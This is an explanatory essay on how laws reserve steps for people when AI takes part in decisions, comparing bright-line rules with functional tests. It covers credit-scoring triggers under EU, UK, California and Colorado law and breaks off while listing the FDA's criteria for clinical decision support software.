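# Bright-line rules and functional tests for tasks shared between people and AI

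## What a rule about shared human and AI work has to settle

Many tasks that one person used to do from start to finish are now shared between people and software. A bank's model scores an applicant and an employee signs the letter. A program marks a patch on a scan and a radiologist decides whether to call the patient back. A coding tool writes a change and an engineer approves it. These are cases of partial AI involvement, where AI does some steps and people do others. Legislatures, courts, journals, armed forces and companies have written rules about which steps a person must still do. Some of these rules depend on a plain fact, such as whether a doctor signed the refusal, and others depend on a judgment about how much the person or the machine contributed. Lawyers were arguing over these two ways of writing a rule long before AI, and much of what they worked out applies here.

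A lender could satisfy a law requiring that "a human must be involved" in ways that differ greatly in how much they help the applicant. In a car loan application, for example, software collects the applicant's bank records and credit history, a model turns them into a score, and another program compares the score with the lender's cut-off and recommends a refusal. The lender then decides, a letter goes out over someone's signature, and someone hears the appeal if the applicant complains. To comply, the lender could pay a clerk to type in the applicant's income, or have an officer look over the score, read the whole file, or press the button that makes the refusal final. It could also print a manager's name at the foot of the letter, or let the software do everything and staff an appeals desk that hardly anyone writes to.

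Who makes the decision in a task depends on how the task is defined. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) illustrates this with an elevator. If the task is to move the car to the requested floor, elevators have run without people since the operators left. If the task includes choosing the floor and calling the car, the passenger makes most of the decisions and the machine carries them out. Similarly, nobody takes part in comparing a loan applicant's score with the cut-off, but the committee that chose the cut-off contributed to every refusal that follows from it. The paper also argues that people are involved in every machine decision, since they choose the training data, frame the question and act on the answer. That seems right, and it means that a rule requiring only some human involvement would rule nothing out.

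Such demands are nonetheless common. The same article cites researcher Ben Green's count of more than forty government policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms. Some forbid decisions made "solely" by an algorithm, some stress the official's discretion, and some call for "meaningful" oversight.

### Four parts of a rule

A usable rule needs a trigger, the condition that brings it into force. For the loan, this might be any use of a score, or only a refusal made solely by software ("solely" is the key word in Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation). The rule also needs a reserved step, the part of the task that a person must do. It needs a test of whether the human part was real, because a person can carry out the reserved step without contributing anything. An officer who approves three hundred refusals an hour is rubber-stamping, or approving them with little or no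 examination. Lawmakers usually want meaningful human review, by a person who understands the matter, looks at the evidence and has the power to change the result. Finally, the rule needs proof, a record from which an outsider can tell a year later that the step took place.

A Colorado law on facial recognition shows how the parts fit together. The trigger is a government agency's use of the technology to make decisions that "produce legal effects concerning individuals". The step reserved for people is a review. The test is in the law's definition of that review, which requires reviewers to have training and the authority to alter the decision. The 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act, which differed from the final text, is a clearer example of proof. It required two people to verify and confirm a biometric match before anyone acted on it, and it required the system to log who they were.

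Drafters who skip one of the parts often do so because they have not asked what the person is there to do. Crootof and colleagues call this the MABA-MABA trap, after the old engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The trap is to assume that a person and a machine together will combine the strengths of both. They may combine the weaknesses instead, and the handover between them can cause new errors. The article's example is Tesla's driver assistance software, which in sixteen known crashes switched itself off less than a second before impact. The reserved step then formally belonged to a human, who had no time to act.

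The article also lists roles that a human might fill, and they call for different tests. If the loan officer is there to catch errors, she needs the file, the time and the power to reverse the score. If she is there so that the applicant has someone to hold responsible, a genuine signature may be enough. If she is there out of respect for the applicant, she needs to listen, even when the answer stays the same. If a rule does not identify the role, an inspector cannot tell which test to apply.

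### Deciding and overseeing

A rule can clearly reserve a step for a person and still leave open what happens when that person does nothing. Suppose the loan officer goes on holiday for a week. If the software cannot send a refusal until she approves it, the refusals wait until she returns. If the software sends every refusal at midnight unless she stops it, a week of refusals goes out without her review.

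Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, build a classification on this difference. A person is constitutive when the process can produce no output without their contribution, and corrective when the process runs by default but the person can prevent, change or override the result. They compare the first arrangement to a gate and the second to a switch. An approval requirement is a gate, even if approval has become routine, and a veto period is a switch. An influential scale of automation levels places these arrangements at adjacent levels, five and six, as if the machine merely had slightly more authority in one than in the other. Baum and Laux argue persuasively that the difference is one of kind. The older term "human in the loop" also blurs this difference. Crootof and colleagues apply it to anyone who can approve or change an individual decision, so it covers the officer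 in both versions of her holiday.

Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared person at a switch, who can step in when needed, may protect people better than a person at a gate who clicks "approve" on every file. They reserve the word "overseer" for someone with the preparation and the position to step in and reduce the risk substantially. Their argument rests on definitions, not experiments, so it leaves open how often a switch protects people better than a gate in practice. The person at the switch also has to act in time. An auditor who reads a lender's logs each month may improve later decisions but cannot help an applicant who was refused today.

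In a small firm, the same officer may approve each refusal and also be responsible for noticing when the model goes wrong. The two roles are logically compatible, but someone who runs a process is less detached from it. Baum and Laux suggest adding another overseer at a different level of the organisation, or having the system point out where the officer's judgment departs from an independent benchmark.

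Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when there is reason to doubt it, threatens both arrangements. The 2021 draft of the AI Act required designers to keep overseers aware of this tendency but gave no guidance on how, and studies of reviewers' accuracy suggest that awareness is hard to rely on.

### Plain facts and judgments

People apply a bright-line rule by checking one or a few plain facts, without weighing circumstances. They apply a functional test by judging what role the AI or the person played in the task, usually by weighing several factors.

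Both bright-line rules and functional tests can be strict or lenient. "Every refusal letter must carry an employee's name" is a bright line that a lender can satisfy with a mail merge, while "No lender may use software to refuse credit" is one that would end instant refusals. Among functional tests, "Staff should give the score appropriate weight" hardly binds anybody, whereas "An officer must reach her own view of each application, uninfluenced by the score" would be very hard to meet.

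A drafter can also choose between a bright line and a functional test separately for each of the rule's four parts, as in these invented clauses for the loan.

| Part of the rule | Turns on a plain fact | Turns on a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The lender used scoring software | The score materially influenced the refusal |
| Reserved step | An employee approves every refusal | A person exercises appropriate judgment over refusals |
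| Test of the human part | The reviewer had training and could reverse the refusal | The reviewer understood the file and considered it |
| Proof | A log of the reviewer's name and the time | The evidence as a whole points to a real review |

Real rules tend to mix bright lines with functional tests. Colorado's facial recognition law requires "meaningful" review, which sounds like a functional test, but its definition depends on the reviewer's training and authority, which an inspector can look up in a personnel file. It doesn't consider how closely the reviewer studied the photographs. The draft AI Act mixed the two in one sentence by requiring that two people had "verified" a match. Counting the people takes no judgment, but deciding whether they "verified" the match takes a fair amount.

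### When it pays to fix the content in advance

Legal theorists call this a choice between "rules" and "standards". *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis, distinguishes the two by when their content is set. Drafters set the content of a rule before anyone acts, whereas a court or agency sets the content of a standard when applying it to something a person has already done. For example, "spend ten minutes on each refusal" is a rule, and "give each refusal reasonable attention" is a standard. The drafters of the rule work out once how much attention is enough, whereas under the standard every lender has to work it out when deciding how to act, and the adjudicator has to do so again in every dispute.

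Rules typically cost more to create, and standards cost more to use. In an invented example, a rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs 20 to write and 5 each time. The rule costs 80 more to write but saves 4 per case, so the two cost the same at 20 cases. The standard is cheaper for 10 cases, at 70 against 110, but for 1,000 cases it costs 5,020 and the rule only 1,100. A bright line therefore suits something a bank does thousands of times a week, but may never be worth writing for something that happens twice a year.

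Kaplow adds that when people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content will be decided later. A small lender without a lawyer can obey a "ten minutes" rule but can only guess what "reasonable attention" requires, and some lenders will guess in their own favour.

The calculation so far leaves out mistakes. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases outside its purpose, and under-inclusive when it misses cases within it. Ten minutes is too long for an applicant who has clearly entered a false name, and too short for a self-employed applicant with three years of complicated accounts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the rule gives a wrong result in one case in ten and the standard in one case in fifty, and that each wrong result costs 30. The cost per case rises to 4 for the rule and 5.6 for the standard. The rule still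 costs less in total eventually, but the break-even point moves from 20 cases to 50.

Over- and under-inclusiveness come from a law's simplicity, though people often treat them as inherent in rules. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012), like Kaplow's earlier work, separates how finely a law distinguishes between kinds of behaviour from when the law receives that level of detail. A rule can be elaborate, with one review time for salaried applicants and another for the self-employed, and a court can apply a standard crudely. Comparing a simple rule with a subtle standard therefore mixes up the two questions. The same caution applies to bright lines and functional tests, which do not match Kaplow's rules and standards exactly. A bright line is a rule in Kaplow's sense that is also simple. A functional test is usually a standard, but if a legislature published a long list of factors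 and weights in advance, it would have a rule that still takes judgment to apply.

The pace of change matters as much as the number of cases. Suppose lending software changes so fast that the drafters must rewrite the rule after every 15 cases but can leave the standard as it is. Over 60 cases, the rule now costs 460, for four versions and their use, and the standard costs 320. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists obsolescence as a weakness of specific rules, along with a box-ticking attitude among those who must follow them. The paper weighs these against certainty and easier enforcement, treats the choice as a spectrum, and recommends that regulators of the most capable AI models begin mostly with broad principles and become more specific over time. This advice assumes that the risks are poorly understood and the safety practices are new. Loan refusals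 are much more familiar, so the case for starting with broad principles is weaker there.

### Why a conspicuous line holds

Kaplow's comparison suits a lawmaker who can impose whichever text costs less. Many rules about AI have no such lawmaker. States negotiate over weapons, journals watch what other journals do, and colleagues in a department have to hold each other to a practice that nobody else enforces. In these cases, it matters whether people can identify the same line and expect the others to keep to it.

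In *The Strategy of Conflict*, a book on bargaining first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) put puzzles to an informal sample of people. In one, two people who cannot communicate each name heads or tails, and both win if they match; 36 said heads and 6 said tails. In another, two people each claim a share of $100 and get nothing if the claims add up to more; 36 out of 40 claimed $50. In a third, two commanders must each send troops to a line on a map, and they avoid a fight only if the lines coincide. More than half of the players on each side chose the river, while fifteen players who avoided it drew fourteen different lines. The map had several roads, so "the road" did not pick out a single line. Schelling calls the obvious meeting place a focal point, and it has to be both prominent and unique. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) explains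 in terms of game theory that when several outcomes would each be stable if everyone expected it, anything that draws attention to one of them can make it rational for everyone to go along.

The samples were small, and Schelling called them unscientific. His argument about retreat matters more for rules. A negotiator who has demanded 60 per cent and falls back to 50 can hold firm there, but one who falls back to 49 looks likely to keep retreating. The line at 50 need not be fair or wise, but its defender can always ask, "If not here, where?" The same reasoning applies to a limit such as "AI may do up to 40 per cent of the work". Whoever defends 40 has no answer to a colleague who proposes 45. Rules such as "none" and "a person signs" are easier to defend. Schelling made a parallel observation about poison gas in the Second World War: "no gas" avoids the questions of how much, where and in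 what circumstances that "some gas" raises.

In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) applied the argument to nuclear weapons. By the end of the 1950s, engineers could build nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs, so the line between the two no longer matched a difference in destructive power. In Kaplow's terms the line was over-inclusive, and its defenders wanted it to be. Opponents of the neutron bomb, a very small weapon that kills mainly by radiation, argued that its relative mildness would tempt armies to use it, which would blur the "firebreak" between nuclear and other war. American arms controllers even dismissed a plan to generate electricity from tiny underground thermonuclear explosions. As far as Schelling could tell, they objected that even "good" thermonuclear explosions were bad and should stay that way.

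It is uncertain how much of the long record of non-use the line explains, and Schelling himself allowed that it might have been luck. He also thought that such lines can give way. An official who dislikes one may look for a low-stakes occasion to cross it, so that it will be weaker when the stakes are high. People can also follow a line in a way that defeats its purpose. During the Korean War, the accepted rule was that Chinese bombing raids started from North Korea, which kept airbases in China off the American target list. Chinese aircraft from Manchuria therefore touched down on a North Korean airstrip before flying on to bomb.

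## Credit: how much influence from a score brings the rule into force

A lender can let software decide to refuse an applicant, then have an employee briefly open the file and present the refusal as a human decision, much as those aircraft used the airstrip. Whether this works depends on what triggers the rule. Legislators have written several triggers that reach credit decisions, and they differ mainly in how much a credit score, a number that predicts how likely someone is to repay, may contribute before the applicant gains any rights.

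### "Solely" in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has the narrowest trigger. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone, such as their reliability or finances. A lender may still automate a refusal if this is necessary to enter into a contract, if the law authorises it, or if the applicant has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must let the applicant give their view, contest the decision and have a person intervene.

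In joint guidelines revised in 2018, European data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely" in Article 22. That reading would be close to a bright line, because any contribution from an employee would take the refusal outside the article. Under the guidelines, a company cannot escape Article 22 by staging human involvement. The oversight has to be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer has to have the authority and competence to change the result. Applying the word "solely" has therefore required a functional test of the reviewer almost from the start.

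The EU Court of Justice then widened the trigger in a different way in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. A lender turned down a loan applicant after receiving a poor SCHUFA score, and the applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. If Article 22 had applied only to the lender, the duty to explain the score would have fallen on a company that didn't know how it worked.

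The Court closed this gap by reading "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of the probability score itself. The calculation was automatic, so it met the "solely" condition. It also significantly affected the applicant because, according to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The score therefore falls under Article 22 when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle and applies even if the applicant never invokes it.

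After SCHUFA, whether the rule applies depends on how heavily the lender relies on the score, even if one of its employees is involved. The Court gave no percentage, and a lender that weighs the score against income and existing debts may well fall outside the ruling. The ruling concerns scores that one company produces and another uses. For a bank with its own model, the question is still whether its refusal was solely automated. In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court added that the person scored is entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied. Even small sums can qualify, since the applicant in that case had been refused a phone contract worth €10 a month.

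In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. The proposal would replace the prohibition with a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. It would also settle a dispute about the contract exception by allowing a lender to treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. Article 22 would still apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but it would restrict lenders much less. The change takes effect only if the Council and the Parliament both adopt it.

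### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and then rewrote Article 22 in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers may make regulations specifying what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

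Parliament thus wrote into the statute the meaning that the European guidelines had given to "solely". UK courts need not follow the SCHUFA judgment, which came after the UK left the EU, but the clause on profiling points them in a similar direction. An officer who only glances at a score before deciding has a weaker claim to meaningful involvement than one who only glances at a bundle of payslips.

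The rule's consequences are milder in the UK than in the EU. A UK lender may automate refusals unless it relies on especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. It must still tell the applicant about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. A lender that is unsure whether its officers' work is "meaningful" can therefore offer those safeguards to every applicant, which is harder under the EU's prohibition.

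### "Substantially replace" in California

California's regulations on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) apply from 1 January 2027. They cover software that processes personal information and "substantially replaces" human decision-making, a phrase close to one in New York City's hiring law. The regulations define this as using the software's output to make a significant decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

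Because of these definitions, the word "substantially" has almost no effect on whether the rule applies. The test is whether the lender has human involvement as defined, so a model that does 95 per cent of the work is outside the rule if the reviewer does the rest properly. An inspector could check the reviewer's training and authority from documents, as under Colorado's facial recognition law, but would have to judge whether she "analysed" the file. The definition does not include how often the reviewer departs from the score, so a very high rate of agreement is at most weak evidence that she does little analysis.

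A covered lender must give notice before it uses the software, and must either let applicants opt out or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Applicants can also ask how the system reached its output. California's rule covers only the provision or denial of a service, and an applicant who gets the loan at 19 per cent interest when the model could have set the rate at 9 has not been denied. Colorado's law covers such pricing if the terms are likely to materially limit the person's access to credit.

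### "Materially influence" in Colorado

Colorado has the broadest of the triggers that measure influence. In 2024 the state passed a general law on AI covering systems that made a consequential decision or were "a substantial factor" in making one, but the law never took effect. In May 2026 the Colorado General Assembly replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The new act defines automated decision-making technology (ADMT) as technology that uses personal data to produce output for making, guiding or assisting a decision about an individual. Its duties apply when the output "materially influences" a consequential decision in one of the areas it lists, which include lending.

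To materially influence a decision, an output must be a "non-de minimis factor" (more than a negligible one) and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count. The definition does not mention human review, so careful review by an officer does not automatically take a refusal outside the law, although it would in California.

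This left lenders to guess what counts as "negligible". In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two alternative definitions and asked for comments on both. The table calls Standard 1 the "trifling" standard and Standard 2 the "substantial factor" standard, after their key words.

| | "Trifling" standard (Standard 1) | "Substantial factor" standard (Standard 2) |
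|---|---|---|
| When a score is de minimis | Its impact on the outcome is only trifling, trivial or incidental | It is not a substantial factor |
| If other factors weighed more | That alone does not make the score de minimis | The score may be de minimis if independent factors played a significantly larger role |
| Questions about the score | Did the decision-maker review it before deciding? Does the decision match it? | Did it play a significantly smaller role than the other information? |
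| Questions about the evidence | Did the decision-maker see the primary evidence, or only the score? | Did the decision-maker analyse other information, and did that information fit the outcome? |
| Questions about the person | Was her judgment independent of the score? | Did she understand the subject, and could she make or change the decision? |

Suppose a lender gives the score a weight of 20 per cent and an officer's assessment of income and debts a weight of 80 per cent. The score is a material influence under the "trifling" standard, because a fifth of the decision is more than trivial, but under the "substantial factor" standard the lender has a good argument that it is not. Standard 2 also brings back the words "substantial factor", which the legislature had just removed from the law.

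Both versions came with the same presumption, which holds until the lender disproves it. A score is presumed to have material influence if it concerns the applicant, if the decision-maker reviewed it before or while deciding (or the software used it to screen what she saw), and if it is consistent with the outcome. These conditions are close to plain facts, so the presumption works as a bright-line rule. The weighing required by the functional test starts only if the lender tries to disprove the presumption.

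The two versions differ in how a lender can rebut the presumption. Under the "trifling" standard, it could show that the officer recorded her own judgment before she saw the score, that she never viewed it, that she decided against it, or that she applied a documented cut-off, such as a minimum grade average for a scholarship. Deciding against the score is an odd ground for rebuttal, because the presumption arises only when the decision is consistent with the score. The recorded prior judgment is the most useful ground, because a timestamp can prove it. Under the "substantial factor" standard, the lender could show that the officer independently reviewed substantial other information, that the outcome fitted this information, and that she had the necessary understanding and authority.

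The officer in a typical lending office sees the score before the file, so she could never meet the "recorded judgment" condition, but she could plausibly meet every condition of the "substantial factor" standard. The law firm blog Byte Back (2026) likewise judged that, with today's workflows, companies would find it easier to escape the act under Standard 2. That standard is close to California's test of human involvement, which covers understanding, analysis and authority, but it is somewhat stricter because it also depends on whether the other information outweighed the score.

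### What happened to the two standards

In an interim draft of 6 October 2026, the department chose the "substantial factor" standard and kept the presumption. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the choice in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* and noted that lenders could also rebut the presumption with consistently applied hard cut-offs, independent review or other evidence from the time of the decision. The draft took its definition from Standard 2 and some of its grounds for rebuttal from Standard 1.

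The Chamber still wanted the words "consistent with the outcome" removed from the presumption. Crenshaw argued that this wording treats correlation as causation, since it covers a trained reviewer who reaches the same answer on independent grounds. That is a fair description. An accurate score and an accurate officer who decides independently will agree about most applicants, and the more accurate they both are, the more often it will be wrong to presume that the score influenced her. But the lender can rebut the presumption, and it holds the evidence about what its officer did. If the state had to prove influence in each case, it would have to show from the lender's records what she would have decided without the score. The department could not do that often, because the legislature gave it money for only 0.4 of a full-time post to implement the act.

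The Chamber also asked the department to confirm that programs which apply fixed, human-chosen cut-offs are not covered, because they exercise no discretion. This would exempt the most mechanical refusals, such as when an applicant scores 579 against a cut-off of 580 and has no officer to persuade. The August draft had implied the opposite. In one of its examples, an organisation refuses help with closing costs because software finds the applicant's income above a fixed limit, and the organisation must make the full disclosure.

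Other business groups made similar requests. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) had already complained in July that Colorado's threshold was much lower than California's. In October, banking and technology groups told the attorney general that the rules might conflict with existing laws and left too little time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The department had offered only a statement that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations".

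The privacy group EPIC, with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, urged the department to strengthen the rules. EPIC's Kara Williams testified at the hearing on 26 October that many of the draft rules would let companies that use ADMT keep avoiding responsibility. The Chamber objected to how easily a lender falls under the presumption, while EPIC objected to how many ways a company could still avoid its duties. Because these are separate features, the department can tighten the rules on one without loosening them on the other.

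The attorney general must adopt final rules on disclosures and consumer rights by 1 January 2027. Rules on material influence are optional under the act, and without them only the statute's definition would apply.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to block the 2024 law, and the US Justice Department joined the case. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI argued that the law compelled speech, burdened interstate commerce, denied equal protection and was unconstitutionally vague. On 27 April the court suspended the deadlines and halted enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that xAI was to file again, if necessary, within 28 days of final regulations or a replacement law. Gibson's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) still listed the case as ongoing on 1 June, after the governor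 had signed the replacement.

Much of what xAI attacked is no longer in the law, including the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. But a company could still raise the vagueness claim against any functional test. It can argue that nobody knows in advance what "materially influence" covers. The presumption is the state's best answer because it specifies which facts put a lender at risk.

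### Review after a refusal

California and Colorado also use human review at different points. In California, a real review before the refusal takes the lender outside the rule. In Colorado, an applicant refused partly because of a covered score can ask for "meaningful human review" afterwards, and the lender must provide it "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The act defines this as review by someone with the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must have training, consider the relevant primary evidence available, and know the score's purpose, its limits and the factors that drove it. She must also not "default to the system output", a condition that can be judged only from how she works.

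The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), added detail. Where feasible, the reviewer should not be the person who made the original decision, or that person's subordinate. The lender must protect the reviewer from retaliation and from influence by upper management. It must finish the review within 45 days and record who the reviewer was, when she did the review, what evidence she had and why she reached her decision.

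One of these requirements is a flat prohibition: "ADMT may not assist in the Meaningful Human Review." One reason for such a rule is that a reviewer who checks one score against another may rubber-stamp both. The rule also spares an inspector from asking how much a second tool influenced the reviewer.

What the line excludes is less clear. The act's definition of ADMT leaves out tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise or translate information, so a reviewer could apparently read an AI summary of three years of bank statements. Such a summary can shape her view as strongly as a score by leaving out the month in which the applicant caught up on missed payments. Under the draft, a review can also consist of correcting the original system and running it again, if the applicant's complaint suggests that it malfunctioned. The ADMT then produces the new answer, even though ADMT may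 not assist the review. The department presumably meant that the reviewer's own judgment must be unaided, but this isn't stated in the text.

One of the draft's examples shows how little a review may involve. A shopper applies for a store credit card at the checkout, and the software refuses the application. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that the shopper's credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal without substantively examining the underlying evidence. This fits badly with a statute that defines the review by its attention to primary evidence, though most lenders would probably choose this kind of review for a store card.

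The draft offers more protection when the harm is greater. If a landlord's software counted rental violations that the tenant was later cleared of, the reviewer has to consider the new evidence. When the harm is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing, the draft presumes that a review is commercially reasonable. A car loan would rarely qualify for this presumption, but the lender would still have to show, with specific evidence about costs, staff and the size of the harm, that it could not reasonably provide a review. The draft lists seven factors for judging commercial reasonableness, so the remedy itself contains another functional test. In October the Chamber objected that the revised section on human review was still more prescriptive than the act.

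### Which lenders the state laws leave out

Under the 2024 law, banks and credit unions could claim full compliance if federal or state supervisors already held them to equivalent standards. The legislature removed this exemption and created none for companies or data under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law, according to the law firm Cooley's *The New Colorado AI Act*. The small-business exemption is also gone, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026), and nonprofit lenders are covered. The remaining exemptions depend on the activity. Fraud prevention, identity checks, anti-money-laundering controls and sanctions screening fall outside the act. A lender may therefore owe no Colorado disclosure if it rejects an application because its fraud model flagged it, but it does owe one if it rejects the application because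 of a repayment score.

California exempts many more. Its regulations apply only to businesses that meet one of three thresholds: annual revenue of about $28 million, personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing such information. The underlying privacy act also excludes personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which includes most of what a lender collects for an ordinary household loan. The regulations therefore apply mainly to credit outside that federal law, such as a business loan to a sole trader. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) predicts that Colorado's rules will drive AI policy more widely because they apply to data that California exempts. This seems right for consumer lending, since a broad trigger has little effect on lenders if the law excludes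 most of their data.

### Triggers that do not measure influence

The EU's AI Act classifies the software instead of the decision. An AI system intended to evaluate a person's creditworthiness or set a credit score is "high-risk", except for systems that detect financial fraud. But the Act exempts listed systems that do not materially influence the outcome of decisions, in wording very close to Colorado's trigger. The exemption covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing the human assessment, or do preparatory work.

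The exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles people, and scoring someone's ability to repay is profiling. A lender therefore cannot take its scoring system out of the high-risk category by having a diligent officer review the scores, even though a score might look like preparatory work, as SCHUFA's defence implied. The classification is a bright line with a narrow functional exception, and a second bright line excludes credit scoring from that exception.

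Once the rules apply, the provider has to document, test and log the system and design it for human oversight. The lender has to assign trained people with the authority to oversee it, assess its effects on fundamental rights, and tell refused applicants who ask what role the system played in the decision. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In its November 2025 package, the Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Council and the Parliament agreed to a new start date of 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other listed uses.

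An older trigger in American credit law is the refusal itself, whether or not a machine was involved. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a creditor that refuses an application must give the applicant an adverse-action notice within 30 days of receiving the complete application. The notice must either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. A statement that the applicant failed to reach the required score, or did not meet internal standards, is not specific enough. If the refusal rests even partly on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the creditor to name the agency and disclose the score.

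A lender owes a refused applicant the notice whether a model, a committee or a branch manager made the decision. Nobody has to establish how much the score contributed, so the length of any human review doesn't affect the duty. In Kaplow's terms, the trigger is over-inclusive as a rule about AI, because it also covers refusals made entirely by people. This does little harm, since those applicants also benefit from knowing why they were refused.

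The federal notice gives less than the other rules do, because it offers no human review and need not reveal that software took part. It can satisfy Colorado's disclosure duty if it also contains what the state requires, including how to learn more about the system and how to ask for review. When a bank's software sends an overdue card account to collections, the bank owes the full Colorado disclosure because, in the draft's example, no federal notice is involved.

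### One refusal under every trigger

Suppose someone applies for a car loan. A credit agency supplies a score of 560, and the lender's software recommends refusal. A trained officer sees the score, spends three minutes on the file of payslips and bank statements, and refuses the loan. She has the power to overrule the software's recommendation but follows it in 97 per cent of cases. The table applies each trigger to this refusal, assuming that the law covers the lender and its data.

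| Rule | Operative words | Does this refusal set it off? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, the lender's own decision | "solely" | Arguable: she has authority, but the review may be a token one | Evidence of what she did in the three minutes |
| EU, the agency's score | "draws strongly" | Probably | Proof that income and debts often outweigh the score |
| UK | "no meaningful human involvement" | Arguable, with the reliance on profiling counting against the lender | Records of reasons for individual decisions |
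| California | "substantially replace" | Probably not, if she analyses the file | Evidence that she reads only the score |
| Colorado, "trifling" standard | "materially influence" | Yes: she saw the score first and agreed with it | A judgment recorded before she saw it |
| Colorado, "substantial factor" standard | "materially influence" | Yes by presumption, but the lender may rebut it | Evidence that the rest of the file played the larger role |
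| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Software intended to score creditworthiness | Yes | Nothing she does |
| US adverse-action notice | Refusal of credit | Yes | Nothing she does |

The last two answers require no facts about the officer. The others depend on how we interpret the 97 per cent and the three minutes, which are both less informative than they look.

The rate of agreement counts approvals as well as refusals. If the software recommends refusing 6 applicants in every 100 and the officer overturns half of those refusals, she still agrees with it in 97 cases out of 100, yet an applicant with a poor score has a 50 per cent chance of approval. If the software recommends refusing 50 in every 100 and she again overturns three, she agrees with it just as often, but that chance is 6 per cent. To find out whether a lender "draws strongly" on poor scores, a court should ask for the rate of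 agreement among applicants with poor scores, as the referring court in SCHUFA in effect did.

Even that rate can't separate influence from honest agreement, as the Chamber complained. The lender could separate them by hiding the score from the officer in a sample of files. If she still reaches the software's answer in 96 cases out of 100, seeing the score changes very little. If she reaches it in only 80, seeing the score alters at least 17 decisions in every 100. None of the triggers requires such an experiment, though the "recorded judgment" exit in Colorado's "trifling" standard would incidentally have produced the same information for each file.

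An officer who spends three minutes on each file can get through 160 in an eight-hour day. Three minutes may be enough for a salaried applicant with heavy debts, but not for a self-employed one with complicated accounts. Under the UK, California and Colorado tests, the same officer could therefore count as really reviewing the first application but only rubber-stamping the second.

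## Medicine: advice a clinician can check and decisions only a clinician may make

A doctor with a computer's advice on her screen is in much the same position as the loan officer with a score. In the United States, federal device law lets a software maker avoid regulation if a clinician can check the reasoning behind the advice. State insurance laws reserve one decision for clinicians, the refusal to pay for care. The federal test applies to the software's design, which is often settled long before a given patient arrives, while the state laws apply to what somebody did in a particular case.

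### Software that a clinician can check

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and a program that helps to diagnose or treat disease can be a device. Its maker may then need the FDA's permission before selling it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the definition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on this exemption, explains the four criteria that a program has to meet:

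1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
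4. It enables that professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that the maker does not intend her to rely primarily on them when she decides about an individual patient.

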